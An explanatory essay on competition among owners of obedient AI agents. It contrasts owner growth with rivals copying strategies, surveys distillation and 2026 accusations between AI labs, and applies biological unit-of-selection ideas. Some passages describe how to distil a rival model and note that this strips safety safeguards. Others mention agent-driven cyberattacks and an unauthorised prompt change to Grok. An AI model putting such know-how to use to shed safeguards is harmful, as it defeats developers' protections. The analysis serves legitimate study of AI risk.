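# Rival owners copying successful AI agents: does selection act on owners or on strategies?

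## Obedient AI agents, rival owners and the two ways a strategy spreads

An AI agent is a software system, built around an AI model, that works on a task over many steps without asking a person before each one. It may read messages, run other programs and spend money. A shop could use one to order stock and set prices, and a ministry could use one to draft rules. The owner of an agent is the person, firm or state whose instructions it follows (writers on AI safety often say "principal"), regardless of who holds legal title. A firm that rents a model from a developer and tells it what to do therefore counts as the owner of the resulting agent.

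When many owners of AI agents compete, some agents will do better than others, and whatever made them do better will tend to spread. It can spread because the winning owner grows until it holds most of the resources, or because rivals copy what the winner does. Either way, a single pattern of behaviour may end up everywhere, but if it spreads by copying, the rivals can keep control of their own agents and resources.

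Suppose that every agent is obedient, meaning that it does what its owner intends rather than what the order literally says. Researchers call this property intent alignment. An obedient agent told to cut warehouse costs will not cancel the fire insurance, because it can tell that the owner wouldn't want that. But an obedient agent need not be good. It will help its owner ruin a competitor. If the owner wants a quick profit that he will regret in ten years, the agent may warn him but will still pursue the profit.

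The assumption that AI agents obey their owners is generous, and nobody has shown how to meet it reliably. It is useful because it rules out the most familiar worry about AI, that an agent will turn against the people it works for. Any remaining trouble must then come from the owners and the competition between them.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that a good deal of trouble remains. A version of the paper also went through peer review for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

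The argument is that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without them. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Once machines do the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears, along with much of the reason to look after ordinary people. Competition then pushes managers and officials to take humans out of the process, and those who hold out lose their place to those who don't. These pressures also reinforce one another. A company that has replaced its staff has more money for lobbying, which makes it harder for a state to protect human work, and a state that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could end in human extinction or something close to it.

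No AI has to plot anything along the way. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on the human power to override AI systems, reads the thesis in just this way, as a claim about competitive selection among many systems in which no agent needs to intend the result. (It adds a route of its own, on which a single AI concerned for human welfare ends up draining human authority of its force, with no competition at all. That is a different problem.)

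Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to stop the process. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, defended the same position in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, saying that humans could lose control even if every AI does exactly what its operators tell it. He doesn't expect alignment to go that well, though. He thinks it most likely that humanity will partly lose control in this way and then fail at alignment too, or that a much faster takeover will come first.

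*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this family of scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption matters more for the timetable than for what happens among agents that are already good enough to run a business, so the question about rival owners can start with such agents.

### Would obedient AI remove the problem?

In the online discussion that followed the paper's release, many readers accepted the worry about power but rejected the claim about alignment. They argued roughly that each owner of capital could have a faithful and very capable agent to manage his share and warn him when a new arrangement would leave him powerless. Because shareholders, presidents and chief executives like having power, the critics expected them to ask for this advice and act on it, which would keep some humans in control. Most of the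 critics thought the danger was that these humans might be very few.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, makes the economic side of this case. If AIs earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to the humans who own it. It is also unclear why competition would push anyone to give up ownership. A person can compete by letting his AIs make as much money as possible, without oversight, and still be the one who spends it. Even in intense competition, the heads of the leading states and companies could, at worst, sit in a bunker while their agents fight, then collect the proceeds. The notes include a rough guess that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

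The defenders replied, in part, that organisations develop and deploy most AI, and that a prime minister or chief executive often serves the institution as much as he directs it. An agent that obeys such an owner serves whatever keeps the institution going, which may have little to do with what any person wants. Duvenaud also doubts that ownership is as secure as it sounds. In the interview with Wiblin, he cites the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but still missed out on most of the new wealth. He admits that he has no conclusive account of how human owners would fail to keep even some small rent forever.

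The critics have the stronger argument on the narrow question of who gets the profits. An obedient agent's earnings go to some owner, and the defenders never fully explain how that would change. But the example of the aristocrats shows that an owner can keep everything he had and still end up with a small share of the total, however loyal his servants are.

The sharpest exchange was over a toy case in which two teams of humans and AIs compete, and whichever has more power after a week survives. Team A's people tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by then. Team B's people give the same order but add that they must stay in charge. A defender of the thesis predicted that A would survive but its people would no longer be in power. A critic replied that B's condition would barely slow it down, because an obedient AI can pursue power just as hard as A's and still let its people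 decide how to use that power. The critic also asked why only one team should survive. The underlying disagreement was about whether staying in charge sets B back once or continually. A single setback would leave B slightly behind for good, whereas a continual one, even if small, would put B further behind every week.

The toy case leaves open how A's approach would prevail. A could absorb B. But B's people could also see A pull ahead, drop their condition and give their own AI the order that A gave. B would then survive as a team, and its people would lose only their caution, not any ground to A.

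### Selection with nobody selecting

Both endings are cases of selection, the process that Darwin described for living things. Selection needs three conditions, which can also hold outside biology, as they do among the sandwich shops on one street. There is variation because the shops don't all sell the same sandwich. There is inheritance because a shop's sandwich stays much the same from month to month, and changes little when the shop opens a second branch or somebody else gets hold of the recipe. There is unequal success because some sandwiches bring in more money than others due to what is in them, so their makers expand or attract imitators. After a few years, the street will sell more of whatever sold well, without anyone having planned it.

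AI agents meet these conditions easily. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a mathematical paper on when humans and AI systems can benefit each other, describes AI systems in nearly the same terms: developers copy, modify and retire them, and performance determines which variants spread. The paper considers competition between aligned variants, which leave resources to humans, and misaligned variants, which keep the resources for their own goals. It finds that if AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, a single insufficiently aligned AI with resources is enough to push the human share down to a baseline or lower.

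If every AI agent obeys its owner, none will keep resources for itself against its owner's wishes. An agent could still serve one owner perfectly and leave nothing for anybody else. Agents could also differ greatly in how they serve their owners, such as how fast they act, how much they risk and how often they stop to ask a person, and selection can act on all of these differences.

Inheritance is the condition that needs the most attention, because a successful strategy can carry over from year to year within one growing firm or spread from one firm to another.

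### Ten firms

In a hypothetical market, ten firms sell spare parts for farm machinery online. Each has a tenth of the market's resources (money, stock, computing power and customers) and an obedient agent that sets prices, buys stock and answers enquiries. An agent's configuration is everything that determines how it acts: its model, prompts, tools, workflow, data and goal. Its strategy is the pattern of behaviour that the configuration produces in competition. At the start, the ten agents have different strategies.

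Then one firm, call it Harrow, finds a better strategy. Its agent follows weather forecasts and moves belts and bearings close to the farms a week before the harvest. It also commits the money immediately, while the other agents wait for a manager to sign.

Suppose first that the rivals can't work out how Harrow does it. Farmers with a broken combine go wherever the part is in stock, so Harrow earns more. It puts the profit into warehouses and computing power, and takes more customers the next season. The others shrink, and a few of them close or sell up. After some years of this process, called owner growth, Harrow owns nearly all of the trade, and nearly all of it runs on Harrow's strategy.

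Now suppose the rivals learn Harrow's strategy within weeks. Perhaps an employee changes jobs, the software supplier sells everyone the same set-up, or somebody studies where Harrow's vans go. By the next harvest all ten agents stock belts early and spend without a signature. Nearly all the trade runs on the one strategy again, but each firm still has about a tenth of it. Harrow has a good month or two before it loses its advantage. This is lateral copying, the spread of a strategy from one owner to another.

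Two measures distinguish the cases. Owner share is the fraction of all resources that one owner holds. Strategy share is the fraction of all resources run by one strategy, whoever owns them. When Harrow grows and nobody copies it, its owner share and its strategy's share rise together, because Harrow is the strategy's only user. When everybody copies it, the strategy share rises from a tenth to the whole, while the owner shares hardly change. A competition authority that counted sellers would find ten and see no problem, even though a farmer who compared the sellers would find that they all behave the same way.

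Every agent stays obedient in both versions. When a rival copies Harrow's agent, he keeps the method but replaces Harrow's name with his own, so the copy works for him. It would therefore be odd to say that Harrow has won the second contest, even though its way of doing business is the only one left.

Most real cases will mix owner growth with copying. Copying takes time, and the originator (the owner who first used the winning configuration) keeps growing during this copying lag. If Harrow buys a failing rival and installs its agent there, that is still owner growth, because Harrow now controls the rival's resources. If Harrow licenses the agent to the other nine owners for a fee, the strategy spreads by copying while Harrow earns money, so the owner's share and the strategy's share may both rise.

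### Why it matters which one happens

Owner growth concentrates wealth in the hands of Harrow's owner, along with whatever political influence it buys, and the trade behaves as he likes. If he later decides that a manager should sign for large orders after all, almost no rivals are left to take advantage of the delay. This is close to what the critics of the disempowerment thesis expect, which is that a few humans will be in charge.

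Lateral copying leaves ownership spread out but makes behaviour uniform. All ten owners have a faithful agent and a decent share of the trade, but each had to drop the signature to keep up. Any owner may bring it back but will then lose ground to the other nine, so in practice they have little left to decide. Because their agents behave alike, an error in the harvest forecast leads all ten to make the same mistake in the same week.

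It is unclear whether this is disempowerment. The profits still go to people, which was the critics' main point. The ten could also agree to restore the signature, or a law could require all of them to do so. One defender of the thesis said he was unsure whether problems that only collective action can solve get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

Copying is also part of the optimistic case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which expects that people who choose culture that is good for them will visibly do well, and that others, including later generations, will copy them. Kulveit and colleagues consider the same process dangerous because, once society can run without human labour, the cultural variants that compete and spread need not be good for anyone. Whether copying benefits people therefore depends a lot on what they can see of a rival's success and which parts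 of it they copy.

This raises several questions for rival owners of AI agents. How much of a winning agent can a competitor copy, and how soon? When does selection act on strategies, with owners as their hosts, and when does it act on the owners? How long must the copying lag be for the originator to dominate the market? In experiments where agents or their operators could copy the successful, did the strategies become the same? If they do, does each owner keep their share of influence, and does it still matter who the owners are? Part of the answer may depend on the law, since secrecy, patents and licences can slow copying or put a price on it.

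## What a rival can copy from an AI agent, and how well

Tansley is one of Harrow's nine competitors in the hypothetical market for farm-machinery parts. Its owner has noticed that Harrow always has the right belt in stock at harvest time, and he wants an agent that does the same. He can't just take Harrow's agent, but he may be able to get parts of it, some far more easily than others.

An agent's configuration has roughly six layers. The weights are the billions of numbers that a developer sets while training a model, and they determine how the model responds to any input. Learned behaviour is what the model picks up in training, such as a habit of checking a part number twice, and a rival can reproduce some of it without having access to the weights. Prompts are written instructions for a particular job. Tools are programs the agent can run, such as a weather service or a stock ledger,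 and the workflow is the order in which it uses them, including the points where it waits for a person. The last two layers are the owner's private data and the goal the owner sets.

Tansley's owner could also ignore all six layers and watch where Harrow's vans go. He would then be copying the strategy without the configuration.

### Renting or downloading the model

Harrow almost certainly rents its model, since training a leading one costs far more than a parts dealer earns. Tansley can rent the same model the same day at the same price, and the copy is exact because both firms send their requests to the same weights. For most owners, the model is therefore one of the easiest parts of an agent to match, even though it costs the most to build, so Harrow's advantage must come from something else.

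Owners can lose access to a rented model, though. The American company Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. In 2026 the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, says the controls effectively kept everyone from using the models until the government lifted them at the end of June. If ten parts dealers rent from one developer, a decision like that would stop all ten agents at once.

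An owner who wants more control can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. He can alter it and keep it as long as he likes. But he has to pay for the computers that run it, and it will usually be weaker than the best closed model.

The copying lag for this layer is the time open models take to catch up. Just Security puts the average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023 at about seven months. This is only a stand-in for the gap between open and closed models, but a reasonable one, because many leading Chinese developers publish their weights and most leading American ones don't. The gap on any particular job could be much longer or shorter. A parts dealer who had to wait seven months for a comparable model would miss one harvest but be ready for the next.

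Just Security attributes the gap partly to computing power. It cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14%. A rival who obtained a perfect copy of a closed model's weights through a leak or theft would still need the machines to run it.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large one. Competitors can do it too if they can query the teacher or obtain the answers it gave other people.

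Suppose Tansley wants a model that answers farmers' questions as well as Harrow's agent does. Tansley first writes thousands of questions about balers and seed drills, covering as many situations as it can think of. It sends them to Harrow's agent and saves each answer, along with any working the agent shows. It then throws out the bad answers, perhaps by checking part numbers against a catalogue or by having another model grade them. This leaves Tansley with a large set of worked examples.

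Tansley then trains its own model on these examples. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's answer becomes more probable. In symbols, if *x* is the question and *y*₁, *y*₂, ... are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training reduces the loss

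*L* = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + ...],

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token after the question and the tokens before it. If the teacher's next word is "belt" and the student gives it a probability of 0.2, that word adds about 1.6 to the loss (using natural logarithms). Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the word adds only about 0.2. Over millions of such adjustments, the student comes to answer as the teacher would, including on questions that resemble the examples without matching any of them.

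A developer that distils its own model can do better than this. An outsider usually gets only the teacher's text, but the developer can also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher gave to every other token. The student then learns that "chain" was nearly as good an answer as "belt".

Some rivals add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts new tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good grade. The teacher can also write the tasks or grade the attempts.

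Distillation would work well for Harrow's answers to customers, since anyone can ask Harrow's agent about a broken baler. Tansley most wants to copy Harrow's decisions about stock, but distillation would work badly there because those decisions go to Harrow's warehouse and suppliers, so Tansley never sees the question the agent faced or the answer it gave. A competitor can therefore most easily distil the part of an agent that deals with the public, while the owner's advantage may well lie in the rest of the agent.

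### How close the student comes

Evidence from 2023 suggested that outsiders could copy little more than a model's style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained fairly small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitating models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving showed that these models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not the knowledge behind it.

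The same researchers found that copying one narrow skill was much easier than copying the whole model. That matters a lot for Tansley, which needs only a model that can answer questions about parts.

Later work also suggested a different general picture. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper about a model that works through problems at length before it answers. The company used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions, to train several smaller models. One of these solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard American mathematics examination, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by trial and error, without a teacher model, that model solved only 47%.

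These results are compatible. The student models of 2023 were built on much weaker models and trained mostly on finished answers, while R1's students were trained on the steps leading to each answer, using problems with checkable results. But DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could use all of its reasoning, and a rival may not have that access. Anthropic, for example, now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model.

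Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim for distillation by outsiders. The company says that in its own research, distillation produced large gains in reasoning, coding and tool use, with fewer exchanges than competitors have already collected. It also says the gains extend to subjects the exchanges barely mention, which is close to the opposite of what Gudibande and colleagues found. A student model that learns to reason better could plausibly improve in those subjects too. But Anthropic wants governments to act against distillation, and its account gives no test scores for these experiments, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

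A student may also lack things its teacher had. Anthropic says the safeguards that keep Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks do not carry over. And students sometimes acquire traits that nobody meant to pass on.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

Most of what the public knows about distillation between competitors comes from companies that say they are its victims. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, about 1% of the alleged total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

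Anthropic says all three targeted Claude's ability to reason through long tasks, use tools and write code, which are the abilities that make a model useful as an agent. DeepSeek also allegedly used Claude to grade answers for its own trial-and-error training.

Other American companies made similar complaints that month. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, and Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at copying its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English.

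The alleged numbers then grew quickly. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports on a June 10 letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. By September, Anthropic had accused seven laboratories and raised its figure for Alibaba to over 151 million. It gave no totals for SenseTime or, this time, for MiniMax.

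| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai | none | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
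| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |
| SenseTime | none | no total |

The September figures cover very different lengths of time. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges come to about 860,000 a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average rate if Alibaba's figure covers all of May, June and July. Alibaba's June figure overlaps with its September one, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

The US government has sided with the American companies. According to Uren, it promised in April to act against distillation campaigns. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes a joint advisory, published in September, in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot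 AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

The accused companies have made few public replies. When Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reported the February accusations for CNN, the network had asked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI for comment, and the article carried no answer from any of them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. It had also not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, went to press. They quote Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic is trying to "kick away the ladder". (Anthropic has since accused SenseTime too.)

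When the Trump administration accused Moonshot AI in July of building its flagship model with Anthropic's technology, China replied that its AI industry had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In September the Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' accusations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and that some American firms have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* reports that the ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary commerce on behalf of private companies.

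Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic, one of the accusers, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its own use of more than seven million pirated books to train Claude.

The counts come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic also has an interest in the accusations, because it competes with the accused laboratories and used the February accusations to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China. The government makes the accusation too in its advisory, but its evidence may not be independent. Judging by the ministry's defence, though, both sides accept that AI companies learn from competitors' models. They disagree about the scale and about whether it is theft.

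A count of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student model has learned. The laboratories allegedly used some of the exchanges to grade or tidy data. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, which has even less to do with learning. Moonshot AI allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Any similarity between those answers and Claude's would not show how well Moonshot's own model had learned to copy Claude, because Claude would have written them.

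Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If that is right, a competitor can start copying a new model within a day. Finishing takes longer, because the competitor still has to train, test and release its own model.

Copyists don't need to question the teacher themselves. Uren describes a market in which resellers of access to American models also sell logs of their customers' requests and the models' answers, which Chinese developers use for training. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such exchanges. In the parts trade, a software supplier that ran agents for all ten dealers might hold similar logs, which could include the stock decisions that Tansley can't see from outside.

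### Prompts, tools and workflow

A prompt is the easiest part of an agent to copy once someone has it, because it is only text. It may run to a few pages, and a departing employee could remember most of it. Some owners publish their prompts. In May 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI began posting the prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, after an unauthorised change had made the chatbot bring up a political topic in unrelated conversations. Anyone can now give those prompts to another model, which will take on some of Grok's manner without having its training.

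Tools and workflow take more effort to copy. Harrow's agent may call a program that reserves space in Harrow's warehouse. Tansley has a different warehouse, so it can copy the idea but has to build its own connection. Some parts of a workflow, however, take almost no effort. Harrow's agent commits money without waiting for a manager, and Tansley can copy this by changing a setting.

In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI agents to carry out cyberattacks with little human help. In its September 2026 report, the company said this workflow had spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available software reproduces much of the necessary scaffolding, the code that gives a model tools and a sequence of steps. In one operation, the human operator mainly edited "skills", files of written instructions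 that an agent loads when it needs them.

This case shows how quickly a workflow can reach very different owners when the code is public, but not who copied whom. Some of the attackers may have arrived at the same arrangement independently, since it is fairly obvious to try with a capable model. Anthropic also sees only the attackers who used Claude.

Workflows and prompts that suit one model may not suit another. If Harrow spent a year adjusting its prompts to the quirks of a particular model, Tansley will get the full benefit of copying them only if it rents the same model, which it can probably do.

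### Private data

Even if Tansley now has the same model, the same prompts and a good imitation of the workflow, its agent may still stock the wrong belts. Before every harvest, Harrow's agent checks ten years of Harrow's records, which show which farms run which machines and what tends to break.

Distillation can't recover much of this. An agent's answer to a customer may reveal a fact from its records, but not the records as a whole unless there is a serious failure. Tansley could get them through a leak or theft, or it could hire Harrow's sales manager, who will remember only the biggest customers. Otherwise it must collect its own data by serving farmers for several seasons.

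A company can speed this up by giving something away. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi did this by offering, and then extending, a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model. Many developers used the model, and Xiaomi allegedly saved their sessions and replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic says only that collecting this data "may" have been the purpose of the trial, and free trials are also an ordinary way to win customers. The method would also work for a parts dealer like Tansley, which could offer farmers free maintenance reminders and learn what machines they own.

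Even a complete copy of the records would be less useful to Tansley than to Harrow, because they describe Harrow's customers, most of whom live near Harrow's warehouses. The records also go out of date as farmers buy new machines, so whoever serves the farmers will always have fresher data than whoever copied the file.

### The goal

The goal is easy to copy, but Tansley's owner has to swap the names so that the agent makes money for him instead of Harrow. The rest of Harrow's instructions may still include goals that he never thought about. For example, an instruction to win as many sales as possible in harvest week will now guide Tansley's agent too, even if Tansley's owner used to care more about the regular customers who buy all year round.

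A copyist can also change the goal on purpose. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship, probably so that its own models could learn to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude's abilities for aims that Anthropic did not share. Distillation can similarly remove the original developer's safeguards, though the copyist may not have decided to drop them.

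A rival who copies an agent therefore doesn't have to keep the original owner's goals. If the rival can tell which instructions produced the success, he may keep those and rewrite the rest. Otherwise, he has a reason to leave them all unchanged.

### Copying from results alone

Tansley's owner may decide all this is too much trouble. He has seen which depots Harrow's vans fill before the harvest, and when, so he tells his own agent to do the same. This costs him nothing and needs no access to Harrow's agent. With a capable model, a one-sentence instruction may be enough, because the agent can work out the orders and deliveries itself.

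The delay depends on how soon success becomes visible. A rival's agent can see prices on a website at once and match them within minutes. The benefit of early stocking appears only at harvest time, so Tansley may have to wait a year before using what it saw.

Tansley may also copy the wrong thing. Harrow's agent times its deliveries by the weather forecast, but someone watching from the road sees only that the vans arrive in the last week of July. If Tansley copies the date and rain then delays the harvest until the middle of August, its belts will sit in the depots for weeks while Harrow's arrive on time. Such errors are more likely when the strategy is complicated. A rival who gets hold of the workflow avoids this mistake because he can read the call to the weather service.

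For an owner like Tansley's, the layers below run roughly from easiest to hardest to copy. The order and the times are judgements, except for the seven-month gap.

| Layer | How a rival gets it | Cost and delay | What the copy loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Writes it himself or edits the originator's | Almost nothing; minutes | Any limits that he leaves out |
| Model, rented | Pays the same developer | A usage fee; the same day | Nothing in quality, but the developer can withdraw the model |
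| Prompts | Publication, a leak, a shared supplier or a departing employee | Almost nothing once he has the text | Some of the fit, if his model or business differs |
| Model, open-weight | Downloads it | Computers to run it; perhaps seven months behind the best closed models | Some ability |
| Tools and workflow | Public code, suppliers, staff or watching results | Days to months of adaptation | Connections to the originator's own systems |
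| Learned behaviour | Distillation | Many exchanges, a decent model to start from and computing power; weeks to months | Whatever the examples did not cover, and often the safeguards |
| Weights of a closed model | A leak or theft | Computers to run it; the chance may never come | Nothing in quality, but he gets no later improvements |
| Private data | A leak, purchased logs or his own years of trading | Up to several years | Freshness, and some relevance to his own customers |

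## What makes owners or strategies the unit of selection

Once Tansley has copied enough of these layers to stock the right belts, two firms in the trade use roughly the same strategy. If that strategy then takes over the market, is it the strategy that has succeeded, or the firms that use it? Biologists have long argued over a similar choice between genes and the animals that carry them. They call it the question of the unit of selection, meaning the kind of thing whose differences in success explain how a population changes.

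### Lewontin's conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to the three principles seen in the sandwich shops: variation, inheritance and unequal success. He defined inheritance to mean that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do the same. A population will evolve as long as all three principles hold.

The geneticist Lewontin says that under these principles, inheritance can be cultural and competitors don't have to be short of resources. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use and one divides faster, selection is already happening. The "individuals" can also be molecules, cells, populations or species.

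Selection can act at two levels in opposite directions. Lewontin describes a mutation called *red* in the mould *Aspergillus*. Inside a mould, the mutant particles multiply at the expense of the normal ones. But a mould with only mutant particles dies, so selection between moulds favours the normal particles. A strategy that is easy to copy could likewise spread among firms while harming those that use it, if the harm comes late.

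For rival owners, the condition to check is inheritance. Firms last for years and rarely have offspring, so the nearest equivalent is a firm's tendency to keep doing well from one season to the next. If no rival can copy Harrow's early stocking of belts, Harrow will tend to keep doing well, and selection acts among owners. If the rivals copy it within weeks, all ten firms will stock belts early next year, so Harrow's one good month is a poor guide to how it will do then. The difference in the firms' success is too brief to change who owns what. The condition still holds among strategies, because early stocking beats waiting in any firm that tries it.

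Fast copying can end selection among owners while selection among strategies continues, but only if the owners have no other lasting differences that affect their success. A dealer with warehouses close to the farms keeps that advantage whatever his rivals copy, and a dealer who is always the quickest to copy keeps his advantage too.

### Replicators, interactors and hosts

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins argued that genes are the units of selection, at least in species that reproduce sexually. Breeding breaks up an animal's mixture of genes, while a single gene can last for many generations. Stephen Jay Gould objected that selection can't act on single genes, because it is whole animals that live or die. In *The Replicator in Retrospect* (2000), Godfrey-Smith suggests that the two sides were stressing different parts of an account of selection they both accepted.

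The philosopher David Hull separated those parts in 1980. In his later wording, a replicator is "an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". An interactor is something that acts as a whole in its environment, and by doing so makes some replicators spread more than others. When soot blackened the trees of industrial England, birds ate more of the pale moths. The moths were the interactors, and the genes for wing colour were the replicators.

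Asking what the unit of selection is therefore means asking both what the copies preserve and what succeeds or fails as a whole. Hull thought both answers mattered equally. Dawkins made a similar distinction between replicators and "vehicles", but he treated a vehicle as a machine for preserving and spreading the replicators inside it.

Dawkins defined a replicator as anything of which copies exist. Critics pointed out that this definition would include human thumbs. Dawkins also had a narrower notion, the active replicator, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* explain as one that influences its own chances of spreading. This is the useful notion for the parts trade. If Tansley copies all of Harrow's prompts, it may copy a line about the colour of invoices along with the instruction to stock early. Only the stocking instruction is an active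 replicator, because it is the reason anyone wants the prompts.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which interactors and replicators are easy to tell apart. Twenty AI agents answer arithmetic problems for money and leave the market if they go bankrupt. Each replacement starts with a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents are the interactors because they go bankrupt as wholes, and the instructions are the replicators because they are copied. In one version of the market, which charged agents for every token they produced, eight of the ten runs ended with all twenty agents descended from a single founder. This happened in none of the ten comparison runs, in which agents left at random. These agents had no owners, though, so the experiment can't show what happens to owners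 when strategies spread.

In the parts trade, the interactor is the whole firm, including its agent, staff, vans, money and customers, because it pays its bills or fails as a unit. The replicator is the winning configuration, or whichever part of it rivals copy. These roles are the same whether Harrow grows or its rivals copy it, but copying changes how much the replicator's future depends on one particular firm.

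In biology, a host is a carrier whose resources a replicator uses and which the replicator can leave for another. A person with flu is a host because the virus can pass to someone unrelated, whereas a moth's gene normally reaches another moth only if the first one breeds. As long as nobody can copy Harrow's strategy, it depends on Harrow much as a gene depends on its moth. Once Tansley runs it too, the strategy can outlast Harrow. But owners may not be equally good hosts, since a strategy may need an owner with warehouses.

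People sometimes also use "unit of selection" to mean whoever benefits. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is mostly a metaphor in biology, where there are facts about which things survived and multiplied but no further fact about who "ultimately" gained. The parts trade is different because its owners are people. Unlike strategies, they can make or lose money, and they can care about how the trade works.

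### Does selection need copies or offspring?

Hull and Dawkins both made faithful copying central to their accounts of selection. Godfrey-Smith objected in 2000 that replicators are "not essential to evolution", and he developed the objection in his book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). On his view, selection needs individuals that reproduce and offspring that resemble their parents, but nothing has to pass intact from one generation to the next. Tall parents tend to have fairly tall children, for example, so selection could make a population taller even if no child had exactly the height of either parent.

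This objection was aimed at replicators, but in the parts trade it is a bigger problem for owners. Harrow grows without having offspring. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich apply the 2009 framework to AI and list the growth of empires, which expand but don't clearly reproduce, among the marginal cases of natural selection. A copied agent, however, is a new individual with an identifiable parent, so by Godfrey-Smith's standard lateral copying can be a better example of selection than owner growth.

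A stricter definition of reproduction would rule out both. The philosopher James Griesemer has argued that in true reproduction, some of the parent's material becomes part of the offspring. Tansley's agent contains no physical piece of Harrow's. Godfrey-Smith replies that this definition handles some viruses badly. Retroviruses plainly evolve, but a descendant need not contain any of its ancestor's material, because the virus goes from RNA to DNA and back to RNA, and the infected cell makes a new coat for it each time.

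If Tansley builds its agent from Harrow's prompts, another dealer's workflow and a developer's model, nobody can say which agent was the parent. Boudry and Friederich warn that when developers share improvements freely, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction" as an explanation. It often helps to trace the components instead, because a prompt or a workflow can have a clear line of descent even when the whole agent does not.

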